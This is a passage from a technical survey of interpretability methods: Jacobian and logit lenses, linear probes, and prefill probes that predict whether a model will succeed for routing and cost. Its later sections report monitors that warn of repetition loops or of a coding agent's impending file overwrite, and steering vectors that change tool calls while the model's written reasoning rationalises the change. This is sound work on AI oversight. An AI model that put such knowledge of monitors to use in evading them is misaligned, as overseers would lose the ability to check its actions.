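In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. This could mean that early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or that an average derivative can't capture how information passes through so many layers. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the next token. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens was useful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

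Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and considers it more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that may reduce these errors by sorting each layer's hidden states into eight groups and averaging the Jacobian separately for each. A lens may also need refitting after further training. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses lenses to study AI agents that give in to a majority, refitted the lens for a chat version of Gemma because the published one came from the base model.

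### The test on GPT-2

An independent test in September 2026 got much worse results for the J-lens on two small, old models. It used 60 new prompts to compare how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, with a practical tie at the remaining layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 50.

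This contradicts the original claim less than it may seem to, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, even in Claude. They designed it to find what a model is working with, which is often not what it is about to write. In the Mars example, a lens that shows "Mars" in a middle layer correctly identifies the intermediate step but fails to predict the next token.

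The GPT-2 test also checked predictions of the next five tokens in the text. The J-lens did worse there too, and in GPT-2 medium the gap was larger for the later tokens than for the first. This result is more serious because predicting several tokens ahead is closer to the purpose of the J-lens. But an unspoken intermediate step may not appear in the next five tokens either, and the test didn't include prompts with known intermediate steps.

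Increasing the J-lens sample from the original 30 text sequences to 150 made almost no difference, and ten had been enough for Claude, so the small sample probably wasn't the main problem. Excluding more of the tokens at the start of each sequence, where hidden states can be unusually large, improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

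Size and model type may matter more. Even GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters, so both models may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the J-lens is meant to reveal. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. *Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), an engineer's analysis of the method, also found that the original J-lens did worse than the logit lens at next-token prediction in GPT-2 medium. The strongest directions in the J-lens matrix had about ten times the effect of the direct residual path and favored grammar and punctuation over content.

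Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J reduced this imbalance. At layer 12, the corrected lens scored 0.294 for agreement with the model's prediction, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. The correction mixes in some of the logit lens, so the higher score doesn't show that the original J-lens was better than it seemed. Parts of the analysis also used small samples.

Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several of the main findings in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a J-lens built from 25 prompts. In some prompts, however, exchanging the answer worked about as well as exchanging the intermediate word. The GPT-2 results are a good reason to check the J-lens on each new model, especially a small one, but they don't refute the evidence from interventions in Claude.

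### Wrong answers with the right information inside

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked for information that a model has but doesn't use. Their prompts assigned a word to each of two keys and then asked for the first:

- KEY1 = [apple]
- filler text
- KEY2 = [banana]
- filler text
- What is KEY1? KEY1 = [

There were about 50 possible words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time. To make the task harder, the filler repeated the wrong word 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word in only 20% of 800 trials. In 64% of the errors it gave one of the other possible words, and in the rest it wrote something else, such as punctuation.

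The researchers then trained linear probes on the trials where the model had chosen a wrong word. The probes had to identify the right one:

| Task and filler length | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe on embedding | Probe on middle layer | Probe on final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 tokens | 20% | 2% | 8% | 74% |
| Two keys, 512 tokens | 0% | 1% | 3% | 39% |
| First value of one key, 256 tokens | 7% | 2% | 4% | 35% |
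| First value of one key, 512 tokens | 0% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

In the first row, the probe recovered the right word in about three quarters of the trials that the model got wrong. The chance-level score on the last token's embedding is a useful check, because that embedding contains nothing about the right word. By the final layer, the information had reached the position where the model answered. Scores were lower with longer filler, which suggests that less of the information arrived or that it arrived in a form that was harder to read.

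Karim and colleagues call the information in the hidden state available and the information in the model's choice of word used. They measure the used share as

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where V is the right word, H is the hidden state and Y is the model's choice. In practice, they can only estimate these quantities. Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the information in a set of answers with error rate ε and M equally likely words:

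I ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

Here h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). With 50 words, the maximum is ln 50, or 3.91 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The probe's accuracy of 74% corresponds to at least 2.32 nats. The model's preferred word among the 50 candidates was correct 25.5% of the time, which corresponds to at least 0.45 nats. The researchers treat the probe's figure only as a rough guide because it comes from error trials alone.

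Karim and colleagues also interpret the formula as showing that a high error rate means little information is used, but the formula gives only a minimum, so a model with a high error rate could still be using a lot. For example, a model that always answered with the next word in the list after the right one ("banana" for "apple", "cherry" for "banana") would never be right, but you could always work out the right word from its answer. The probe results are better evidence than this formula that the model failed to use the information it had.

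Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, makes a similar theoretical distinction between two sources of a model's avoidable prediction error: information missing from its internal representation, and the final prediction step misusing the information that is there. Much of the failure in the first row of the table seems to be of the second kind.

### Which experiments can show use?

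A probe that succeeds on wrong answers shows that the right information is present. It doesn't show whether the model ignores the information, uses it too weakly or needs it in another form. Several run-time interventions can help to distinguish these cases:

1. Remove the probe's direction from the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Compare this with removing a random direction of the same size.
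2. Replace the value, for instance by exchanging the directions for "apple" and "cherry". If the answer becomes "cherry", later layers read that direction. This is better evidence than removal, because general damage would rarely produce the one predicted answer.
3. Strengthen the direction for the right word in trials that the model gets wrong. If the model then answers correctly, later layers can use the information, but something else was outweighing it.
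4. Use activation patching to copy one component at a time from a run with a right answer, to find where the two runs diverge.

The intervention has to come before the last layers. After the final layer, the model only converts the state into logits, so a change there can alter the answer without showing how the rest of the model uses the information.

Mazaheri's work includes a good example of removal with controls. He first copied in the residual stream from a run with another language, which often switched the answer to that language's symbol. When he repeated this at layer 39 with the J-lens direction for the new language removed, the rate of switched answers fell by 11 to 19 percentage points. Removing an equally large random component had almost no effect, and removing the directions for other languages had almost none on average. But at least half of the original effect remained, so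 the model was also using something outside the new language's direction.

The results of a probe and an intervention together suggest different conclusions:

| | Changing the information changes the answer | Changing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | The information is present, and the model uses it | The model may ignore it, or have another copy |
| **Probe fails** | The information is present in a form the probe can't read | There is no evidence that the information is there |

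In the bottom row, the researcher has no direction to change and has to copy the whole hidden state from another run.

Karim and colleagues looked for the source of the models' errors by patching, which meant copying activations from runs with harmless filler into runs where the repeated wrong word had misled the model. In three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late feed-forward layers tended to work against it. In one Gemma model, switching off one head increased the right word's lead over its competitor by 0.51 logits, and switching off another reduced it by 0.32. The errors therefore seem to come from competition between components, at least in these artificial prompts.

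The researchers also tried repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Because the repetition puts a new copy of the answer close to the question, the result shows that the model can do the task at short range. It doesn't show that the model still had the original information after 1,024 tokens. The researchers designed controls with irrelevant or wrong reminders but didn't report the results.

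### Comparing probes, lenses and attention scores

| | Attention scores | Probe | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How strongly one position reads from another | How easily a chosen fact can be read from a hidden state | Which words a hidden state usually makes more likely, now or later |
| What it needs | Attention weights | Hidden states and labeled examples | Hidden states and a one-time average over many prompts |
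| Does it show the source? | Yes, for direct reads | No | No |
| Typical false alarm | An attention sink with little content | Information the model doesn't use | A word that doesn't affect this answer |
| Typical miss | Information that came by an indirect route | Information in a form the probe can't read | A concept with no single-token name |

Attention patterns, probes and the J-lens can together narrow down where an error began. Suppose the model says the key is in the box when the text says it is in the drawer. If no head attends much to "drawer" and a good probe can't find the location at the final position, the information probably never reached that position. If several heads attend to "drawer" but the probe still fails, the heads may have copied something else, or the probe may be too simple. If the probe finds "drawer" but the J-lens ranks "box" higher, the information probably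 reached the final position but a competing signal was stronger. Swapping the two words' directions in a middle layer would test that explanation.

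## Can hidden states predict success before the model answers?

At the end of prefill, the model has processed the whole prompt but hasn't written anything. A system that could predict at this point whether the answer will be right could let the model answer, have it abstain, allow it more computation, or pass the question to a stronger model. The hidden state at the last prompt position is a natural basis for this prediction because, as *LLM Router* (2026) points out, it is the only one that can draw on the entire prompt.

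### From a score to a decision

Suppose a probe estimates that a small model has a probability p of answering correctly. An answer costs 1 cent from the small model and 10 cents from a large one, and a wrong answer costs 50 cents to put right. The large model is right 95% of the time. The expected costs in cents are:

- Small model: 1 + 50 × (1 − p)
- Large model: 10 + 50 × 0.05 = 12.5

The small model is cheaper if p is above 0.77. Its expected cost is 6 cents at p = 0.9 and 21 cents at p = 0.6, so the system should pass the second question on.

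If a wrong answer costs $5 instead, the large model's expected cost rises to 35 cents. If a person can reliably answer for 20 cents, the system should then abstain and ask that person unless p is above 0.962.

These thresholds only work if the probabilities are calibrated, so that the model correctly answers about 80% of the questions with p = 0.8. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no question would reach the threshold of 0.77, and the large model would have to answer all of them.

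The example also assumes that the large model is equally reliable on every question, but both models may do poorly on the same ones. *ReLope* (2026), which studies routing for models that read images and text, notes that passing a question to the large model sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so a better AUROC doesn't always produce a better system.

### Probes at the end of the prompt

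Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested such predictions on math and coding problems. They read the hidden states at the markers that end the user's message and open the model's reply. These markers are the same for every question, so any information about the question must have moved there. The method was as follows:

1. Have the model answer each question several times. For success rates, this was 50 times for the Qwen models but only 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that is more expensive to run.
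2. Record the success rate, or whether the most common of five answers is right.
3. Train a linear probe for every layer and marker position, and choose the best one on validation questions.
4. Test that probe once on new questions.

The final test matters because, in one case, the chosen probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 on the validation questions to 0.63 on the test questions.

One dataset came from the AMC, a math competition for secondary school students, whose results show how hard people found each problem. The researchers compared the probes with two baselines that saw only the text. One used the words in the question, giving rare words more weight (a method known as TF-IDF), and the other used only its length. These are the Spearman correlations across models:

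| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Words in the question | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

The hidden states predicted how hard students found a problem better than they predicted how often the model would solve it. Noise may explain part of the gap, since five attempts allow only six possible success rates and many problems will tie. But even with 50 attempts, the correlation for the Qwen models was only 0.64.

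For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results still predicted failures better than human difficulty did at every level of reasoning effort.

### Why longer reasoning is harder to predict

GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that going from low to high raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. This decline in the probe's ability to predict success complicates using probes to decide when a model should reason for longer.

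However, the two results don't cover the same questions. The accuracy figures are for MATH, a set of competition problems, while the AUROC is an average over the first three datasets below:

| Dataset | Test questions | Accuracy, low → high | AUROC, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 1,319 | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.77 → 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 30 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.73 → 0.38 |
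| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.79 → 0.69 |

On MATH, the AUROC didn't fall. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model at high effort got 28 of the 30 questions right. The AUROC of 0.38 therefore depends on how the probe ranked just two failures.

The paper also reports that a small neural network recovered much of the lost accuracy, with an average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. That result depends on the same two failures, and the network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K. The AMC result is much stronger evidence that longer reasoning can make success harder to predict.

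An early hidden state may not determine whether the model succeeds, because the model samples its reasoning one token at a time. It can make a mistake on an easy problem, or notice and correct one on a hard problem. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the model always solves them, while it solves the hard ones 20% of the time. A score that perfectly separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.92. If longer reasoning raises success on the hard questions to 80%, the same score has an AUROC of only 0.78. The score still separates the questions perfectly, but it predicts failure less well because the model now solves most of the hard ones.

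The AMC results fit this explanation. As effort rose from low to high, the probe's correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while its correlation with human difficulty hardly changed (0.84 to 0.83).

*HARISSA* (2026), a system for choosing among local models of different sizes, found that hidden states predict correctness better after the answer than after prefill. However, waiting for the answer saves less computation. Running every size and keeping the answer with the highest score gained only about one percentage point over the 27-billion-parameter model, at twice the latency.

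### How much does the text alone reveal?

A probe needs access to the model's internals, so it should beat a classifier that uses only the words in the question. On math problems, it often clearly did. For single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier.

The text-only baseline came much closer to the probe on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where a problem counted as solved if at least one of five programs worked. The probe scored 0.91 and the baseline 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 0.69 and 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. With 341 test problems, differences this small are uncertain. The wording of a programming problem may reveal its type, and some types are much harder than others.

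In *HARISSA*, how well a text classifier predicted success depended strongly on the task. Its AUROC was 0.74 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. A reader can often see that a puzzle is hard, but can't tell from a medical question whether a particular model knows the fact needed to answer it. The prefill probe did better than the text classifier on every task.

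A probe on hidden states can beat a simple text classifier even if the hidden states contain nothing that the text lacks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on words, but it did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the same text.

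### What routing saved

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options: two models with 7 billion parameters and the three effort settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Their router picks the option i with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where pᵢ is the estimated chance of success, cᵢ is the usual cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap option has p = 0.85 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ = 0.2, their scores are 0.83 and 0.75, so the router picks the cheap one. If the cheap option's chance of success were 0.5, its score would be 0.48 and the router would pick the expensive one.

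These are some of the results on MATH, with every system giving five answers per problem and using the most common one:

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every problem | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Router with perfect predictions | 95.7% | $6.37 |

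When the researchers also counted the cost of reading the prompt with every model, the router reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, about 70% less than high effort costs for the same accuracy. But medium effort alone does nearly as well without a probe. The router with λ = 0.2 was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than medium effort and cost 12% less. The probe's contribution is clearer with λ = 0, where the router was a full percentage point more accurate than any single option and cost 29% less than high effort.

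Routing helped less on the other datasets. On GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every question gave 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, while matching that accuracy with the router cost $0.47. On AIME 2025, the router matched high effort at about a third lower cost, but the dataset has only 30 questions.

A probe may also fail on questions from a dataset it wasn't trained on. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.54 on MATH, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.73 on GSM8K, better than the probe trained on GSM8K. The researchers didn't test whether probes transfer between math and code.

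*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that simple classifiers on the hidden state of the last prompt token can compete with more complex routers, so the added complexity may not be necessary.

### Flagging damaged prompts

Real prompts contain spelling mistakes, missing words and errors from scanned documents. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested whether a probe could identify the damaged prompts that a model would get wrong. They used five models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and asked them science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. They damaged the prompts by deleting words, replacing them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambling letters or inserting irrelevant sentences, at rates from 10% to 100%. In one example, deletions reduced the question to "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" but left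 the answer choices, including the correct "dry palms", intact.

The probe used the hidden state at the final prompt position after the network's first block. Its average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the model. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts identified 16.4% to 33.4% of the failures, compared with 10% for random flagging. Between 57.6% and 76.6% of the flagged prompts failed.

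Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 65 of those are among the 250 that fail. It has caught 26% of the failures and missed 185. Even if all 100 flagged prompts failed, it would catch only 40% of the failures. A score like this can help choose which prompts to check first, but unflagged prompts can still fail.

The probe may also be detecting how damaged a prompt is rather than whether the model can still answer it correctly. These figures combine all levels of damage, and heavier damage causes more failures. Garg and Beck note this problem and avoid it in some of their other tests by comparing prompts with equal damage. Attention in the first block has access only to the original words, but that may be enough to detect that a prompt contains too many function words. A separate probe on the first block distinguished damaged science questions from clean ones with an AUROC of at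 least 0.95.

Most of the recovery seems to happen after the first block. In a 10-layer model trained on number sequences, the researchers copied clean hidden states into runs with damaged input. In the first layer, this had about 20 times as much effect at damaged positions as at undamaged ones. By the fourth or fifth layer the undamaged positions mattered more, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The pretrained models showed a similar shift. The first-block probe therefore estimates the risk before the model has done much to repair the damage. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, so the study can't show whether such early warnings work for long reasoning.

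### Adding trained parts to a frozen model

Three other methods leave the language model's weights fixed but train larger additions than a linear probe: *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026), *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026).

| | IntroLM | Multi-Head Latent Control | Context-answer metamodels |
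|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | An extra token after the prompt | Tokens the small model has generated | The prompt |
| What it predicts | Whether the answer will be good enough | Whether a stronger model should take over, and whether to ask for information, use a tool or abstain | The average hidden state of the coming answer |
| What it costs | Added weights under 1% of the model's size, and over 100,000 labeled answers for training | Less than a day on one GPU for a 9-billion-parameter model | About 1,300 GPU-hours for the whole research project |
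| What it saved | Up to half of the calls to a large model and about a third of the latency | 27% to 53% of the large model's cost across benchmarks, and up to 90.7% on phone tasks | Not measured |

IntroLM appends a special token to the prompt and trains a small set of extra weights that act only at that token. For a hidden state h and a weight matrix W, the model normally computes hW. At the special token, it computes hW + hBA, where B and A are the added weights. A classifier takes the token's final hidden state as input. Earlier tokens can't attend to the special token, and IntroLM leaves it out of the key-value cache, so the model's answers stay the same.

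The frozen model supplies most of the predictive power, as these AUROC scores for Qwen3-8B show:

| Predictor | General questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 0.758 | 0.718 |
| Classifier on the last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.810 |
| IntroLM | 0.891 | 0.863 |

The special token helped more on HotpotQA, where prompts average about 1,500 tokens. A version that read only the first 512 tokens scored 0.778 there, so reading the whole prompt matters. Stopping after 24 of the model's 36 layers did less harm, giving an AUROC of 0.879 on the general questions.

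Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues measured the savings in the table against a router based on a text classifier. On average, IntroLM made 30% fewer calls to the large model on general questions and 41% fewer on HotpotQA, at the same reliability. But they treated the large model as always right, so a question that both models would get wrong counted as a success if the router sent it to the large model. The savings could be different if the routers were compared at equal real accuracy.

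One version of IntroLM, built on Qwen3-8B, was trained to predict whether the smaller Qwen3-1.7B would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.838, compared with 0.842 for a version built on the smaller model itself. The predictor apparently relies mostly on how hard the question is, not on information that only the answering model has. Predicting one model's success from another's hidden states is useful because closed models don't expose theirs. *LLM Router* uses an open model's prefill states to predict the success of other models, including closed ones.

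By default, Multi-Head Latent Control waits for the small model's whole response before deciding whether a large model should take over, so it doesn't predict success before the answer. A variant decides after the first 200 generated tokens. With one pair of Qwen3-VL models, that variant scored 0.65 on average and cut the large model's cost by 38%, compared with 0.66 and 44% for the default.

The 90.7% saving comes from AndroidWorld, where a model carries out multi-step tasks on a phone. The combined system succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with 58% for the large model alone, and the cost fell from $2.70 to $0.25. This calculation treats the small model as free. Total input tokens rose from 14.7 million to 16.5 million, so the saving depends on the small model being very cheap to run.

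Telling the small model, Qwen3.5-9B, not to answer when unsure worked badly. It declined to answer only 4 of 1,581 questions about locating items on a screen and 28 of 1,000 general knowledge questions. The trained predictor raised accuracy on the screen questions from 47% to 64%, close to the large model's 65%.

Better predictions can also justify using more resources. Ghasemabadi and colleagues used the predictor to decide when Qwen3-VL-4B should search the web. The number of searches rose from 67 to 518, and the score on trivia questions rose from 0.29 to 0.76.

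A context-answer metamodel uses the prompt's hidden states to predict the average hidden state of the answer, not whether the answer is correct. He and Jiralerspong had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 prompts four times each, averaged the hidden states over each answer at one layer, and trained metamodels to predict this average. The best one explained 88% of the variance on new prompts from the same source and 72% to 76% on two other datasets.

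An average over hundreds of tokens probably reflects an answer's topic, language and style much more than a single decisive word, so this result doesn't mean that 88% of the answer is settled in advance. For example, a long answer in which the key is in the drawer could have nearly the same average as one in which it is in the box.

The forecasts may be more useful for predicting broad kinds of behavior. The researchers trained probes on real answers to detect behavior such as deception or content about self-harm, then applied them to the forecasts. For all four groups of behavior, this method predicted behavior better than using the prompt's hidden states directly, though some gains were small. Some versions also forecast how much a model's answers to the same prompt will vary, which otherwise requires repeated sampling.

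### Could attention scores do the same job?

Most of this evidence comes from hidden states, not attention weights or propagation scores. Even the "Attention Probe" in *ReLope* combines the hidden states of different tokens using weights it learns itself, not those of the model's attention heads. It did better than a standard probe in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

A propagation score such as RIFT might help predict failures on questions about long documents, where a model can fail because the relevant sentence never influences the answer position. It would probably help less with hard math problems, where the model can have access to every word and still not find the solution. A useful test would be to add the score to an ordinary prefill probe and check whether it predicts failures that the probe misses.

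## Can the measurements warn of a failure or an action before it happens?

A prediction made from the prompt can't take account of anything that happens later. A monitor can, because it keeps reading a model's hidden states or text while the model works, and it raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Monitors can do three different jobs:

- Response classification judges a finished response.
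- Failure detection raises an alarm while a failure is under way.
- Early warning raises an alarm before the failure starts, when there is still time to stop the model or have it try again.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of scoring monitors doesn't distinguish early warning from detection. Suppose a response starts repeating itself at token 900 and continues until token 4,000. One monitor raises its first alarm at token 700, another at token 950 and a third at token 4,000. If researchers score each response by the monitor's highest reading, all three monitors can have the same AUROC, although only the first raised an alarm before the repetition began.

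### Warnings of repetition loops

Their alternative, PREWARN, requires data that mark the token where each failure begins, known as the onset. It works like this:

1. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as an alarm on 5% of healthy responses.
2. Find the lowest threshold that stays within this limit on validation data, and keep it fixed.
3. Run the monitor on new responses and compare its first alarm with the onset.

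Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B sometimes get stuck in a loop, repeating the same text until they run out of tokens. De Negri and colleagues tested whether measurements can warn of these loops before they start. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked those marks in the test data. The researchers then trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began.

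In Apertus, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but warning coverage, the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that a probe flagged, was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. A rule that flagged only the last token of responses that hit the length limit could never give a warning, yet it had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models.

These are the results for probes on the unmodified models, with a limit of 5% false alarms:

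| Model | Detected loops with an alarm before the onset | Same share for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before the onset |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The researchers also trained small additions to the layers below the probe, which requires a second run through those layers. The median first alarm then came as many as 232 tokens before the onset on Apertus, but on Mistral it still came after the onset. Warning coverage more than doubled, while the share of loops with an early alarm hardly changed at the same layer. Many of the extra flags fell long before the onset, and a response counts only once however many flags it gets.

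On Mistral, the probes flagged the tokens just before a loop about as often as earlier ones, so there may be little sign of a loop until it begins. On programming and medical prompts from sources left out of training, the share of early alarms from the unmodified models fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

None of six simple rules based on length, repetition or the model's confidence warned much more often than random alarms. Attention may give some warning. De Negri and colleagues describe a study in which a score based on attention statistics rose before looping began, but this was an average over responses to prompts that induced it.

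### Reading a file change before the command exists

An agent's action can be easier to define than a failure. *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash* (Sarfati, Goodfire, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict that a coding agent was about to change or delete an existing file.

The agent worked on real software issues and could run shell commands. The prompt asked for a fix in 200 runs. In another 100, it asked only for a diagnosis and forbade changes to existing files. After every command, the test software compared the files with their original contents. Of 7,914 commands, 546 changed or deleted at least one file.

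The probe read the hidden state at the marker that opens a tool call. By then the model had committed to using the tool but had not written any of the command.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent also had a separate editing tool, which it used for nearly all of its file changes. The probe's AUROC was 0.981, but a predictor given only the upcoming tool reached 0.959, so the probe may have mostly detected the choice of tool. Sarfati therefore removed the editing tool and paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, such as another Python script. The paired commands came from different runs but from similar steps, with prompts of similar length.

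The final test used 350 matched calls from four software projects left out of training:

| Predictor | Calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | All 350 | 0.986 |
| Probe trained only to recognize Python commands | All 350 | 0.655 |
| Step, prompt length and whether the model wrote any reasoning | All 350 | 0.576 |
| Probe | 194 without written reasoning | 0.978 |
| Probe | 156 with written reasoning | 0.994 |
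| Language model that read the reasoning | 156 with written reasoning | 0.893 |
| Word counts in the reasoning | 156 with written reasoning | 0.893 |

With shuffled labels, the probe did no better than guessing, so the type of command and the stage of the task explain little of its success. A probe has the clearest advantage on the 55% of calls without reasoning, where a monitor that reads only the reasoning has no input. The comparison with the language model is less fair, because that model received only the reasoning and a short description of the setting, while the hidden state could also contain information from all the earlier commands and their output. A language model with the full transcript might have done better.

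The signal was much weaker earlier in the reasoning. A similar probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 one token before its usual position to 0.77 sixteen tokens before it. A monitor could therefore block the command, but would have little time to act before the model started writing it.

With a threshold set on the training projects, the probe caught 166 of 177 overwrites and flagged 5 of 175 matched harmless calls. Most of the false alarms were attempted edits that failed, for instance because the text to replace wasn't in the file. Most of the overwrites it missed were indirect, such as running a script that rewrote files. The probe seems to detect that the model is about to attempt an edit, whether or not it succeeds.

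However, the model never changed an existing file in the 2,110 calls it made under an instruction to leave them alone, so every overwrite in the test was permitted. The study can't show whether the probe would catch a forbidden edit, because the hidden states may be different when a model disobeys.

### Tool choices before reasoning begins

Some choices can be predicted much earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. When applied to the hidden state just before the first reasoning token, the probe had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end.

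To test whether this signal affects the choice, the researchers averaged the hidden states from cases with and without a tool call and took the difference. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this vector while the model worked. Each figure below comes from 100 new examples with the strongest setting:

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
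| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices. When adding a vector did change a choice, the written reasoning often defended the new one. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. With such a vector added, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

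These results show that the direction can influence the choice, but not that the choice was final before the reasoning began. The researchers applied the vector throughout the reasoning as well as to the prompt, so it could have influenced the choice at any point.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changed the hidden state at only one position in one layer. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, and kept only the pairs in which Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" one. They took the difference between the two requests' hidden states at the last prompt position after layer 24 and averaged it across pairs. Adding this vector to the hidden state for new "discuss" prompts always produced a tool call, and subtracting it for "write" prompts always prevented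 one.

They then used the same vector in long customer service conversations with 16 to 43 tools available. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it induced calls in 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text. For a random vector of the same length, the corresponding rates were 1.5% and 0.0%. This is good evidence that the model uses the signal, but most of the calls still happened after the subtraction, so other parts of the hidden state must matter too. The model had reasoning switched off, so the signal came immediately before the call and not hundreds of tokens earlier.

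*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a similar effect in five models, where steering more strongly along one direction raised the tool-call rate from near zero to near one.

### Predicting what an agent will do from its outputs

Users of commercial models can't read hidden states, but they can test how an agent responds to changes in its input. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) measures whether an agent's action changes when the decisive information changes and stays the same when irrelevant details change. "Causal" here refers to the experimenter's changes to the prompt, not to a mechanism inside the model.

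For example, suppose an agent must choose which of a customer's two cards to charge, and its notes say that the customer has canceled one of them. The agent's choice should change if the notes name the other card instead, but not if they mention a different delivery day.

Jia tested whether a score of this kind could predict whether six commercial models would succeed on 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite. The models had to name the file that needed changing, and an answer counted as a success if the right file was among the top three and the model broke none of the task's constraints. A baseline that used the model's identity, its confidence, its consistency over repeated answers and several features of the issue had an AUROC of 0.873. Adding the score raised this to 0.935. The gain remained when Jia left out any one model or any one software project.

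This is useful evidence that outputs alone can predict part of an agent's performance. But finding the right file is only an early step in fixing a bug, and the test didn't cover harmful actions. The method is also slow for a live warning because each prediction used ten runs, or 18,000 runs for 1,800 combinations of model and issue.

### Does the probe recognize the situation or the action?

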